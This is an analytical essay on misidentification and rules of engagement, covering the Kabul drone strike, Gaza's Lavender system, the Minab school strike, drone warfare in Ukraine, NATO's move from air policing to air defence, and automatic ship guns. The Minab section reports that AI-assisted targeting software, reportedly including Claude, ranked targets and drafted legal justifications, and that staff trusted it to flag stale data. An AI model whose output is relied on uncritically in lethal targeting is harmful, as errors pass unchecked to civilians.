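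In a press briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its head, General Kenneth McKenzie, described the day hour by hour. His staff had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, and several mentioned a white Corolla. They put up to six drones over a compound they believed ISIS-K planners were using. At 8.52 a.m., a white Corolla arrived and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed it to another compound, where three men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, intelligence arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with objects that the watchers took for explosives. At 4.51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, closer than it had been all day. The missile hit two minutes later.

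The second compound contained an office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International. Reporters for *The New York Times* found that the bag held a laptop and the containers held water. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported, so the handover of the bag had caught the watchers' attention.

Little in the eight hours of video could distinguish a bomber from a man running errands, since both would collect a bag, pick up passengers and load a car. Each observation had a likelihood ratio close to one, so by Bayes' rule it should barely have changed the odds that the man was a bomber. The car's description was also weak evidence, because white Corollas were very common in Kabul. The strongest link was the first stop, which made everything the team saw afterwards look suspicious.

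The strike team took the precautions in the published procedure. It waited until the car was stationary and used a single missile with a fuse set to burst inside the vehicle. It believed the only people present were two adult men. Investigators who later studied the footage found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, told reporters that the team "100% did not pick up on the child", according to CBS News.

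Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of the classified report, attributed the deaths to execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. Analysts supporting the team could add context only through a secure chat. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly connected to that house and that car. Said found no violation of the law and judged the team's use of the rules of engagement understandable.

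McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed but that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life, and both statements can be true. Eight hours was long enough for the team to form a belief, and they could have used some of that time to test it, for example by finding out who occupied the building where the men unloaded the jugs. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias. One way to do that would be to assign a colleague to argue that the driver was harmless.

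Requiring greater certainty might not have helped, because the people involved were already convinced. McKenzie said that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard than the "reasonable certainty" required that day. But if a team feels 98 per cent sure and is wrong, raising the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent changes nothing. Requiring another kind of evidence, such as a source on the ground, might have changed the outcome, but the Americans had almost nobody left in the city to provide it.

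Said warned against drawing general lessons from a "very unique" strike carried out under extreme time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputed this, arguing that his account raised questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The time pressure was unusual, but drone operators routinely infer who people are from how they move. In the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union asked how many earlier victims had died through the same bias. Few strikes receive this much scrutiny, so nobody outside the military can answer.

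### Tighter rules in Afghanistan, 2009

Rules that do nothing to correct a wrong belief can still reduce its harm by keeping heavy weapons away from places where a mistake would kill many people. General Stanley McChrystal tried this in July 2009, soon after taking command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. His directive allowed air strikes and artillery fire on houses only under narrow conditions. Troops could call for this fire support in self-defence if they had no other option, but McChrystal expected them to break off a fight near civilians when they could do so safely.

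The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths and attributed them to one side or the other. The number it attributed to international and Afghan government forces fell sharply.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by international and government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, killed in air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| All civilian deaths in the conflict | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
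| American military deaths (approximate) | 155 | 315 | 500 |

The share of civilian deaths caused by these forces fell from 39 to 16 per cent while the fighting grew worse. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the directive's effect from that of other changes, and the directive covered only half of 2009. Still, the number of American troops roughly tripled over the period, which would normally have led to more air strikes and civilian deaths.

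American military deaths also roughly tripled. Many soldiers blamed the rules, but deaths rose about as fast as the number of troops, so the totals do not show whether the directive increased the risk to each soldier. The death rate might have fallen without it.

The best-known case came on 8 September 2009 in the village of Ganjgal, where insurgents ambushed a column of Afghan troops and their American advisers. The advisers asked repeatedly for artillery and air support, and headquarters refused or delayed it. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from wounds. A reporter with the column wrote that officers had cited the new rules. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the battalion's command post, because the directive still allowed supporting fire for troops in such danger. The rules may still have contributed if officers feared being punished for wrongly approving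 fire more than for wrongly refusing it.

Restraint may also have protected troops. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. After a typical incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians, an average-sized district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq. The comparison cannot rule out hidden differences between districts, and the study measured the effect of civilian casualties, not of the directive.

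If the Afghan result is right, the soldiers' objection and the general's policy could both have been correct. A patrol that goes without an air strike takes on more risk immediately, while other patrols benefit in the following weeks, so soldiers under fire see only the risk. General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal in 2010, kept the limits but barred subordinate commanders from adding stricter ones without his approval. This addressed a common complaint that lower headquarters had made the rules tighter than McChrystal intended.

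### Gaza: how much error commanders accept

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel used software to propose targets faster than analysts could. A system called Gospel mainly suggested buildings, and another, Lavender, suggested people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the six, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target.

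Kahn and colleagues, in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, judged the reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later newspaper investigation, they argued that the outcome reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. This brief remark rests on a single article and is not enough to dismiss what the six officers described. The two accounts could also both be true, for different units or months.

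The decision to accept a list's error rate matters more than how long an officer spends checking each name. If commanders accept a list on which one name in ten is wrong, about 3,700 of 37,000 people are on it by mistake. Reporters described Lavender as rating most of Gaza's more than two million people, so 3,700 mistakes would mean a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2 per cent, which would look excellent in a test report. A longer check would remove some of the errors only if the officer had evidence that the software had not already used.

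The officers also told *+972* that in the first weeks of the war, commanders permitted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant. Over 100 strikes, an allowance of 15 would permit 1,500 civilian deaths, while a 10 per cent error rate would mean that 10 of the intended targets were wrongly identified. The officers' figures are disputed, and few strikes would reach the full allowance. But if the allowance was anything like that high, making Lavender perfectly accurate would have saved far fewer civilians than lowering the limit on expected casualties.

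### Iran: a school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. UN and Iranian officials had put the toll at 168 or more. The missiles hit the building that planners had targeted. It stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American record still described it as military.

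Officials involved in the inquiry anonymously told reporters about the Pentagon's internal report on the strike. A wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Central Command prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Kahn and colleagues cited an earlier study in which an Army corps with Maven and 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000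 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Before the war with Iran, Maven cut some of the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes.

The officials blamed outdated intelligence, the rush to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day, and too much reliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, so they were reassured when it flagged nothing. If the officials are right, this was automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies.

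No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has maintained that people make the final decisions on what to attack. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed the people who had supplied old data. Maven's ability to recognise objects, which the same article put at roughly 60 per cent, probably had little to do with the strike. Even a perfect image classifier would have found a building at the right coordinates, and a person or program would still have had to check whether its use had changed.

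The 2015 instruction required the list of places that American forces must not strike to be kept in the same national database that described military facilities. If this was still true in 2026, one wrong entry could have defeated two safeguards by putting the school among the targets and keeping it off the protected list. The analyst's 2019 note was independent evidence, but it never reached the people who needed it.

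Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school, because they map the civilian surroundings of a target, which in this case included a playground. The Pentagon had built up teams of them after the Kabul strike, but Hegseth later cut their numbers by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without being compulsory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

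UN investigators reached a harsher conclusion than the American officials. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Their finding also covered a strike that day in the town of Lamerd, where tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The findings do not bind any court. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to delay the Pentagon's own report. The report's evidence about Maven has therefore come only through officials who described it selectively.

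### Small drones and the people they follow

Some of the failures in Kabul and Minab came from not seeing enough, or not looking. Operators of first-person-view (FPV) drones have a close view. They steer a small aircraft carrying explosives by live video in their goggles, often to within a few metres of a person. If a clear view were enough to ensure restraint, these weapons would rarely hit civilians.

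UN human rights monitors in Ukraine counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Many of the victims were in or near the southern city of Kherson, across the river from Russian positions. Human Rights Watch documented attacks there on people walking, cycling, driving and riding in ambulances, and analysed videos of such attacks that Russian military-linked channels had posted online. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians in the area and that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity.

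Better identification would not have saved these victims, because the operators either could see that they were civilians or did not care. Identification rules can prevent honest mistakes, but they have no effect on a force whose commanders order or tolerate such attacks. Only discipline and punishment can restrain such a force. Some units published the videos as propaganda, which suggests that the operators did not expect to be disciplined or punished.

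Operators acting in good faith can also misidentify targets. An FPV drone has a short flight time, and its picture often breaks up near the ground, when the operator most needs it. Bringing an armed drone back can be dangerous, so a crew that has found no soldiers has a reason to attack a doubtful target. Software that completes the final approach also has limits. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

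Larger drones have a mixed record too. Holewinski and the analyst Larry Lewis reported in 2013, using classified data from Afghanistan, that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. They recommended better training for drone crews in avoiding civilian harm. The result contradicts the common assumption that watching a target for longer makes a strike safer, though outsiders cannot check whether commanders had given the drones harder targets.

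A close view lets a crew show restraint if it wants to. Ukrainian drone operators have accepted the surrender of Russian soldiers who signalled to the camera, and have guided them across the front line. An artillery crew firing at the same position from ten kilometres away would not have seen the soldiers signal.

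## Political control over who may open fire

A pilot may see a target clearly and still lack permission to fire. On 19 September 2025, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew through Estonian airspace for about 12 minutes, without flight plans and with their transponders off. Finnish F-18s shadowed them until Italian F-35s took over and escorted them to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, Airforce Technology reported. Everyone involved knew the jets were Russian MiG-31s. The danger was what might happen after a shootdown, so a more accurate sensor would not have changed the outcome.

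### The cost of a correct shot

The formula for the firing threshold weighs the harm of hitting a harmless object against the harm of sparing a hostile one. It assumes that hitting a hostile object costs nothing, which is roughly true in the middle of a war. In peacetime, the intruder's crew may die and their government may retaliate. If Ce is the cost of a correct shot, firing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × Cw + P × Ce, while holding fire still costs P × Cm. Firing is then the cheaper choice when

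P > Cw / (Cw + Cm − Ce)

provided that Cm is larger than Ce. Suppose a mistaken shot is four times as bad as sparing an intruder. If a correct shot costs nothing, the threshold is 80 per cent. If a correct shot does half as much harm as sparing the intruder, the threshold rises to 89 per cent. If it does as much harm, firing is never the cheaper choice, however certain the identification.

Governments can reserve the decision to fire for someone who can judge the diplomatic consequences, such as a minister or a senior allied commander. They can also require steps before a shot, such as a radio call and a close approach, which give the intruder time to leave and officials time to talk.

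A pilot who flies close to an unknown aircraft to identify it can also warn its crew and collect evidence, neither of which is possible when firing from 30 miles away. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Forces News that British interceptors, often a pair, come alongside or behind the aircraft and make visual signals to its crew. The crew learns that someone is watching and can turn away. The interceptors can also photograph the aircraft and its weapons, which is useful if the other side later denies the flight, as Russia did over Estonia.

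Most such encounters end without incident. *Taking the Pulse* (Momtaz, 2025) asked seven analysts whether NATO should have shot down the MiGs. One of them, former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu, said NATO scrambled jets around 400 times across Europe in 2024, mainly for Russian aircraft approaching without flight plans, transponders or radio contact.

Turkey accepted the consequences of a correct shot in November 2015, when its F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the Syrian border. By Turkey's account, the bomber had ignored repeated warnings and spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Fighters on the ground killed one of its two airmen as he parachuted. Russia did not attack Turkey, but it imposed economic sanctions and moved long-range air-defence missiles to Syria. Turkey reported another Russian violation of its airspace only two months after the shootdown. The dispute lasted until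 the Turkish president expressed regret in June 2016.

### Whose permission a pilot needs

The Baltic states of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other NATO members take turns sending theirs. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) explains that a visiting pilot may use only as much force as the country below has agreed to. The pilot's own government may add a national caveat, a limit on how allied commanders may use its forces. NATO's military command also sets conditions, and the strictest condition determines what the pilot can do.

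International law leaves governments considerable freedom to decide when to fire on intruding aircraft. According to Just Security, a state may destroy an intruding drone as law enforcement, since nobody is on board. Most experts would allow a state to shoot down a crewed aircraft only in self-defence, and only if milder steps have failed or have no chance of working. A neutral country must also stop the warring sides' military aircraft from crossing its territory. Switzerland shot down both Allied and Axis aircraft on this basis in the Second World War.

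The article argued that Estonia could reasonably have treated the three MiGs as a possible armed attack in progress. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that "there was no immediate threat assessed". Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that the jets had not been flying towards the capital and that their weapons did not suggest an acute threat.

National caveats also hindered NATO's ground troops during riots in Kosovo in March 2004, in which 19 people died. Some contingents could not help others because their governments had barred them from controlling crowds. In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), Lungescu said that such limits had "made things much harder to coordinate". But a parliament may agree to send jets only if it can limit when they fire.

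### Who had to look: the reports of October 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland in unprecedented numbers, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot several down. Digi24's *Un pilot suedez de Gripen nu a putut doborî o rachetă rusească* described the shootdowns as the first known use of force by NATO members against Russian air threats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

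On 8 October the *Financial Times*, citing four NATO officials, reported that allies were discussing changes to their rules of engagement. According to Petriv's summary of the article, *NATO Considers Letting Pilots Fire on Russian Aircraft After Airspace Violations*, some members required pilots to confirm a threat visually before firing, while others accepted radar data or a judgement based on the target's direction and speed. Some governments wanted a more assertive response, and others feared a direct confrontation with a nuclear power. According to European Pravda's *FT* (2025), countries bordering Russia had started the talks with French and British support, and the proposals included arming surveillance drones.

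A week later, *The Telegraph* named Italy and Spain among the countries that required visual confirmation, according to Kohanets's *NATO Could Soon Let Allies Shoot Down Russian Jets Without Warning*. The *Financial Times* and *The Telegraph* relied on unnamed officials, and the rules are secret. The claim that allies' rules differed is well supported, since two newspapers reported it separately, but the evidence that Italy and Spain were in the stricter group is weaker.

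*The Telegraph* also described a draft common standard under which an aircraft's "weaponry and trajectory" would determine whether it was a threat. Radar can measure a trajectory, but somebody usually has to get close to see which missiles are under a wing. Under the proposed standard, pilots might therefore still have had to inspect crewed jets up close. They would have been checking what the aircraft could do, even if they already knew whose it was.

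General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe, wanted a single air and missile defence system without national caveats. B92's *Green light to be given today?* (2025) quoted NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte as saying that such restrictions "reduce our effectiveness". But according to Avionews' *NATO reassures over the shooting down of Russian fighter jets*, Rutte told NATO parliamentarians that the alliance would fire only at a real threat, not because of an occasional entry into its airspace, and left the rules to the military leadership.

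Kohanets reported that the Baltic states wanted to turn their air-policing mission into air defence. More cautious allies objected that air defence was a wartime measure, since it would mean closing civilian airspace and automatically engaging any unauthorised Russian aircraft.

### From air policing to air defence

The distinction between air policing and air defence goes back decades. *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited centre in Germany, describes air policing as law enforcement and air defence as warfighting. In *Providing a Clear Message*, published in Air Force Magazine in the mid-2010s, a German general at NATO's air headquarters said that jets on policing duty could not engage an aircraft unless they returned to national command.

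In March 2026, Grynkewich confirmed to the US Senate that NATO was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence. Centrum.cz's *Střela za víc než milion dolarů na dron za desítky tisíc* called this the first such revision in decades. By June, according to DroneXL (2026), *Politico* was reporting a proposal to let Grynkewich move air-defence equipment between countries and change alert levels without each government's formal approval.

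Pressure on governments was growing. In late May, a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. Știrile ProTV's *Schimbare importantă la NATO. Decizia pregătită după dronele explodate în România* also reported a NATO official's view that Iranian ballistic missiles launched towards Turkey early in 2026 had strengthened the case for a common approach. DW reported that stray drones had led to the fall of Latvia's government.

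NATO leaders meeting in Ankara agreed in July to upgrade the Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said pilots would have a wider mandate, including destroying "objects that pose a threat", according to The Straits Times' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*. ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026) reports that Pevkur said the main difference was in the authority given to Grynkewich and the pilots, but would not give details.

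Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from a defence newsletter, reports that authority to engage now belongs to Grynkewich, who delegates it through the air operations centre at Uedem to aircrews. Once a crew has identified a threat and ruled out danger to others, Pevkur said, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". He made an exception for national caveats, so governments can still restrict what their own jets do. Großwald also noted that NATO's military command, rather than a national government, would now have to answer for a mistaken shot over Vilnius.

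The Lithuanian defence ministry later confirmed that the switch took place in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). NATO now describes air defence as including fighters, ground- and sea-based missiles, and counter-drone systems. Italy, Turkey and Spain sent the first jets under the new arrangement, according to Antena 3's *NATO trimite în România avioane F-18 din Spania*. Two of them were the countries that *The Telegraph* had listed as requiring pilots to see a target.

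### Stray drones

The first drones the Baltic mission shot down probably belonged to Ukraine, which NATO supports. Ukraine had been launching long-range drones at Russia, and Estonia and Latvia blamed Russian jamming for sending some of them off course.

In March 2026, Estonia detected Ukrainian drones in its airspace in time to act and let them pass. According to BB.LV's *Estonia Explained Its Refusal to Shoot Down Ukrainian Drones in Its Airspace* (2026), Pevkur was worried about firing toward Russia and did not want to give Moscow grounds to claim that Estonia had started a war.

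On 19 May, in an operation directed by a Latvian control centre, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over southern Estonia with one missile. Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reported that air surveillance units had tracked the drone before it reached Estonia and that the target "was visually identified before the engagement". The Estonian Defence Forces called this vital for protecting civilians in peacetime. Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A first for the “Carpathian Vipers” Detachment* added that the pilots had completed the procedures for identification, approval to engage and limiting risk. In the Romanian account, Uedem scrambled the jets for an alert, but in the Estonian one they were already on a training flight, so it is unclear how quickly the system responded.

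French Rafales shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June. The Aviationist (2026) reported that the jets took off to intercept and identify it, and that NATO's command then ordered them to engage. Latvia's defence minister told reporters that NATO's command had taken the final decision, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The shootdown came a month before the Ankara summit, so the new mandate partly formalised what NATO had already done. A French army spokesperson still called the drone unidentified after its destruction, and it remained unclear whether it was Russian or Ukrainian.

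In September the new mission fired for the first time over Lithuania, when an Italian jet destroyed a drone that had entered from Belarus. Italy's defence minister said the drone "most probably" came from Russia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*). It had been over the country for about half an hour, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026). The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said afterwards that investigators were still working out the object's type, purpose and origin, but he thought it very likely carried explosives. Early accounts did not make clear whether the pilot had seen it before firing.

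In all three shootdowns, the pilots or their commanders fired without knowing for certain whose drone it was. The Estonians thought the drone in their case was probably Ukrainian. The pilots or commanders needed to know that nobody was on board, that the drone might hurt people if it flew on, and that the wreckage would fall somewhere safe. A visual check is a much better way than radar to tell whether anyone is on board.

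| Date | Object | What the defenders knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three MiG-31s over Estonia | Type and owner certain | Escorted out |
| March 2026 | Drones over Estonia | Probably Ukrainian | No shot, for fear of Russia's reaction |
| May 2026 | Drone over Estonia | Seen by the pilot; probably Ukrainian | Shot down |
| June 2026 | Drone over Latvia | A drone; owner unclear | Shot down |
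| September 2026 | Drone over Lithuania | Type and origin unclear even afterwards | Shot down |
| November 2026 | Suspected Kh-101 over Poland | Not identified in bad weather | No shot |

Political limits on opening fire remain even where targets are easier to identify. After Russian missiles fell in Poland in November 2026, Rutte said the allies had no consensus on shooting down drones or missiles over Ukraine itself, the German aviation news article *NATO* (2026) reported. A missile over western Ukraine during a Russian raid is easier to identify than one that has crossed into Poland, because a much larger share of the objects in the air over Ukraine is hostile. The obstacle is that allied pilots would be fighting in the war.

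### Drones over American bases

US commanders have had their own dispute over drones at home, where a drone's owner is more likely to be a hobbyist than an enemy. On 17 nights in December 2023, drones flew over or near Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, and the military did not shoot any down. Federal law allowed it to disable drones only around certain designated facilities. General Gregory Guillot, who commands US forces in North America, told senators in February 2025 that there had been about 350 drone detections over some 100 military installations in the previous year.

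In December 2025, Hegseth signed guidance that widened base commanders' authority, and the Pentagon announced it the following month. Commanders no longer had to wait for a drone to reach the fence. They could treat unauthorised surveillance of a designated site as a threat in itself, and could judge each case on all the circumstances.

The new guidance enlarged the area in which a commander may act against drones, but did not make drones easier to identify. Aircraft farther from a base are more likely to be flying lawfully, so a smaller proportion of the aircraft in the larger area are threats. This makes false alarms more common unless commanders also get better information.

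In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a high-energy laser borrowed from the Pentagon. Anonymous officials told American reporters that the officers had mistaken party balloons for Mexican drug cartel drones. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso up to 18,000 feet, but lifted it about eight hours later. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, attributed the closure to a cartel drone incursion. The anonymous officials instead said that the FAA had not had a proper chance to assess the laser's danger to aircraft.

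The incident does not directly test Hegseth's guidance, because the guidance was written for base commanders and Customs and Border Protection is a civilian agency. But it shows that even under a permissive rule at home, the people firing a laser need to know about other aircraft nearby as well as the target, because the beam can travel past the target. About two weeks later, the military used a laser to destroy a drone near Fort Hancock, south-east of El Paso. According to members of Congress, the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection.

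Requiring approval from political leaders doesn't guarantee restraint. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, American radar operators adjusted their filters to show smaller and slower objects. Over the next few days, US fighters shot down three more objects over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. President Joe Biden approved all three shootdowns, and Canada's prime minister also approved the one over Canada. Pilots had flown past the objects but could not identify them. Biden later said they were most likely private or research balloons. His opponents had been criticising him for letting the Chinese balloon cross the country, and that pressure may well have favoured firing.

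### Arguments over looser rules

Supporters of looser rules expect them to deter intruders. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst in Momtaz's collection, thought NATO was right not to shoot at the MiGs but should threaten to do so next time. Rachel Rizzo of the Atlantic Council said that Turkey's shot in 2015 had sent Russia a clear message. Defence24's *Poland yesterday, Finland and Estonia today. More aircraft will enter NATO airspace* argued in November 2026 that Russia may take NATO's failure to say when it would fire as permission to continue.

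The evidence for deterrence is thin. Turkey reported a new violation soon after its shootdown, and incursions on NATO's eastern flank continued after the mission changed in August 2026, though nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise. Deterrence also cannot stop drones that stray because of jamming, since nobody chose to send them there. Other analysts rejected the comparison with Turkey. Jaanika Merilo of the Estonian Academy of Security Sciences said the Turkish pilots fired in a combat environment after repeated warnings, whereas NATO was on a peacetime patrol over Estonia.

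The argument from speed is stronger. The Polish defence minister said that one of the Kh-101s of 20 November came down about 62 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. At a cruising speed of roughly 700 kilometres an hour, it would have flown that far in about five minutes. That leaves little time for a fighter to reach the missile, let alone for ministers to confer. But ministers don't need to confer during the flight if they have cleared the pilot to fire in advance, as the Swedish pilot was. Governments can therefore accept the argument from speed and still require a pilot to look at the target before firing.

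Getting close enough to look can also endanger the pilot. In October 2022 the Ukrainian pilot Vadym Voroshylov had to eject from his MiG-29 after debris from a drone he had shot down hit it. Hegseth objects to restrictive rules mostly because he thinks they endanger troops and limit their freedom to fight. In a 2024 book, he recalled telling his platoon in Iraq to ignore a military lawyer's briefing on when they could shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher. In September 2025, he told assembled generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". That argument fits a firefight better than a peacetime patrol, where the pilot can usually stay safe by not approaching and most of the people at risk from a mistake are civilians.

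Those who favour tight rules worry about escalation and division among allies. Justyna Gotkowska of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw warned that a single country's decision to shoot down a Russian jet could split NATO, which might be what Russia wants. She still wanted allies to agree beforehand on specific scenarios in which a shootdown would be an option. Linas Kojala, who runs a Lithuanian think tank, also wanted chains of decision settled in advance, but he did not favour automatically firing at jets that pose no imminent threat.

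Another reason for caution is that shooting down a misidentified airliner would damage the alliance far more than most stray drones could. Tight rules can also do harm, as the residents of Galați discovered, and the consequences may become political. A government that has seen Latvia's government fall over drones may fear inaction more than a mistaken shot, although a mistaken shot usually brings more blame.

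### Distrust of sensors or political caution?

If distrust of sensors explained the strict rules, governments would have no reason to hold fire once they were certain what a target was, and allies with the same equipment would have similar rules. If political caution explained them, governments would sometimes hold fire even then, and their rules would vary with how much each feared the consequences.

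The incidents with the MiGs over Estonia and the Ukrainian drones of March 2026 support the political explanation, because the Estonian government did not give doubtful identification as its reason for holding fire in either case. NATO's refusal to shoot over Ukraine also supports it.

Differences between allies also suggest that political caution shapes the rules. NATO members share radar data through a common air-defence system, and Italy and the Netherlands both fly the F-35. Dutch F-35s helped shoot down the drones over Poland in September 2025. At the time, according to *The Telegraph*, Italy required its pilots to see a target before firing. Since both countries fly the same aircraft, its sensors cannot explain Italy's rule, although Italian commanders may have trusted them less. Dutch pilots may also have looked before they fired, so the case does not show that the Dutch relied on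 radar.

The timing of the changes is also better explained by political caution than by better sensors. NATO loosened its rules after drones had hit homes and alarmed governments, and its leaders cited the threat rather than any improvement in radar's ability to tell drones from light aircraft. But NATO also sent more surveillance planes and ground-based systems to the eastern flank, and the better coverage may have made commanders more willing to delegate.

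Distrust of sensors explains the visual check much better than it explains who has the authority to fire. The Estonian military valued seeing the drone because a mistake could kill civilians, a concern that makes sense only if radar alone might mislead. The Swedish pilot did not fire on 20 November because the rule required seeing the object and did not accept a radar track instead. No minister's hesitation stopped the shot, since NATO had already given conditional clearance.

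## Where weapons may fire automatically

The Swedish Gripen pilot had to see a suspected cruise missile before firing at it, but many warships carry a gun that can fire at the same kind of missile without anyone seeing it or pressing a trigger. The best known is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, which the US Navy and many allied navies have used since the 1980s. CNN reported that in January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

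### Why a ship's gun may fire by itself

The crew has little time to react. Because of the curve of the earth, a radar 15 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives 84 seconds later. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres per second takes 30 seconds. The Phalanx can hit missiles only within about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds. A sailor who had to notice a symbol, understand it and press a button could use up most of that time.

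Civilian aircraft also don't fly towards warships at the speed and height of an anti-ship missile, so nearly every target that does is hostile, and a missile has nobody on board. The firing threshold is low because failing to shoot down a missile may kill dozens of sailors, while shooting one down by mistake usually destroys only hardware.

The gun has a short range, so the crew can keep friendly boats and helicopters out of the small area it covers. They can switch on the automatic mode only when they expect an attack, and someone can switch it off.

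A fighter pilot on a peacetime patrol usually has none of these advantages. The pilot's missile can reach tens of kilometres, airliners and allied jets may be in the area, and the pilot often has minutes to look. The object over Poland probably had nobody on board either, but the pilot could not tell that from a radar track.

Phalanx accidents have happened when something friendly was within the weapon's short range. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radars. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was on its automatic setting and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the battleship. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived.

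Leaving a ship's defensive gun out of automatic mode can be more dangerous than using that mode. When Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, its crew had not switched the Phalanx gun to automatic.

### From manual to automatic

Most of these defences have several settings, which differ in what a person has to do before a launch.

| Setting | The computer | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Finds and tracks objects | Chooses the target and fires |
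| Semi-automatic | Also ranks targets and prepares the shot | Must approve each launch |
| Automatic, supervised | Also fires at any track that meets preset conditions | Can stop it |

Before the Phalanx fires in automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it could still turn to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. The gun does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so the safety of friendly aircraft depends on pilots staying clear and on the crew knowing where they are.

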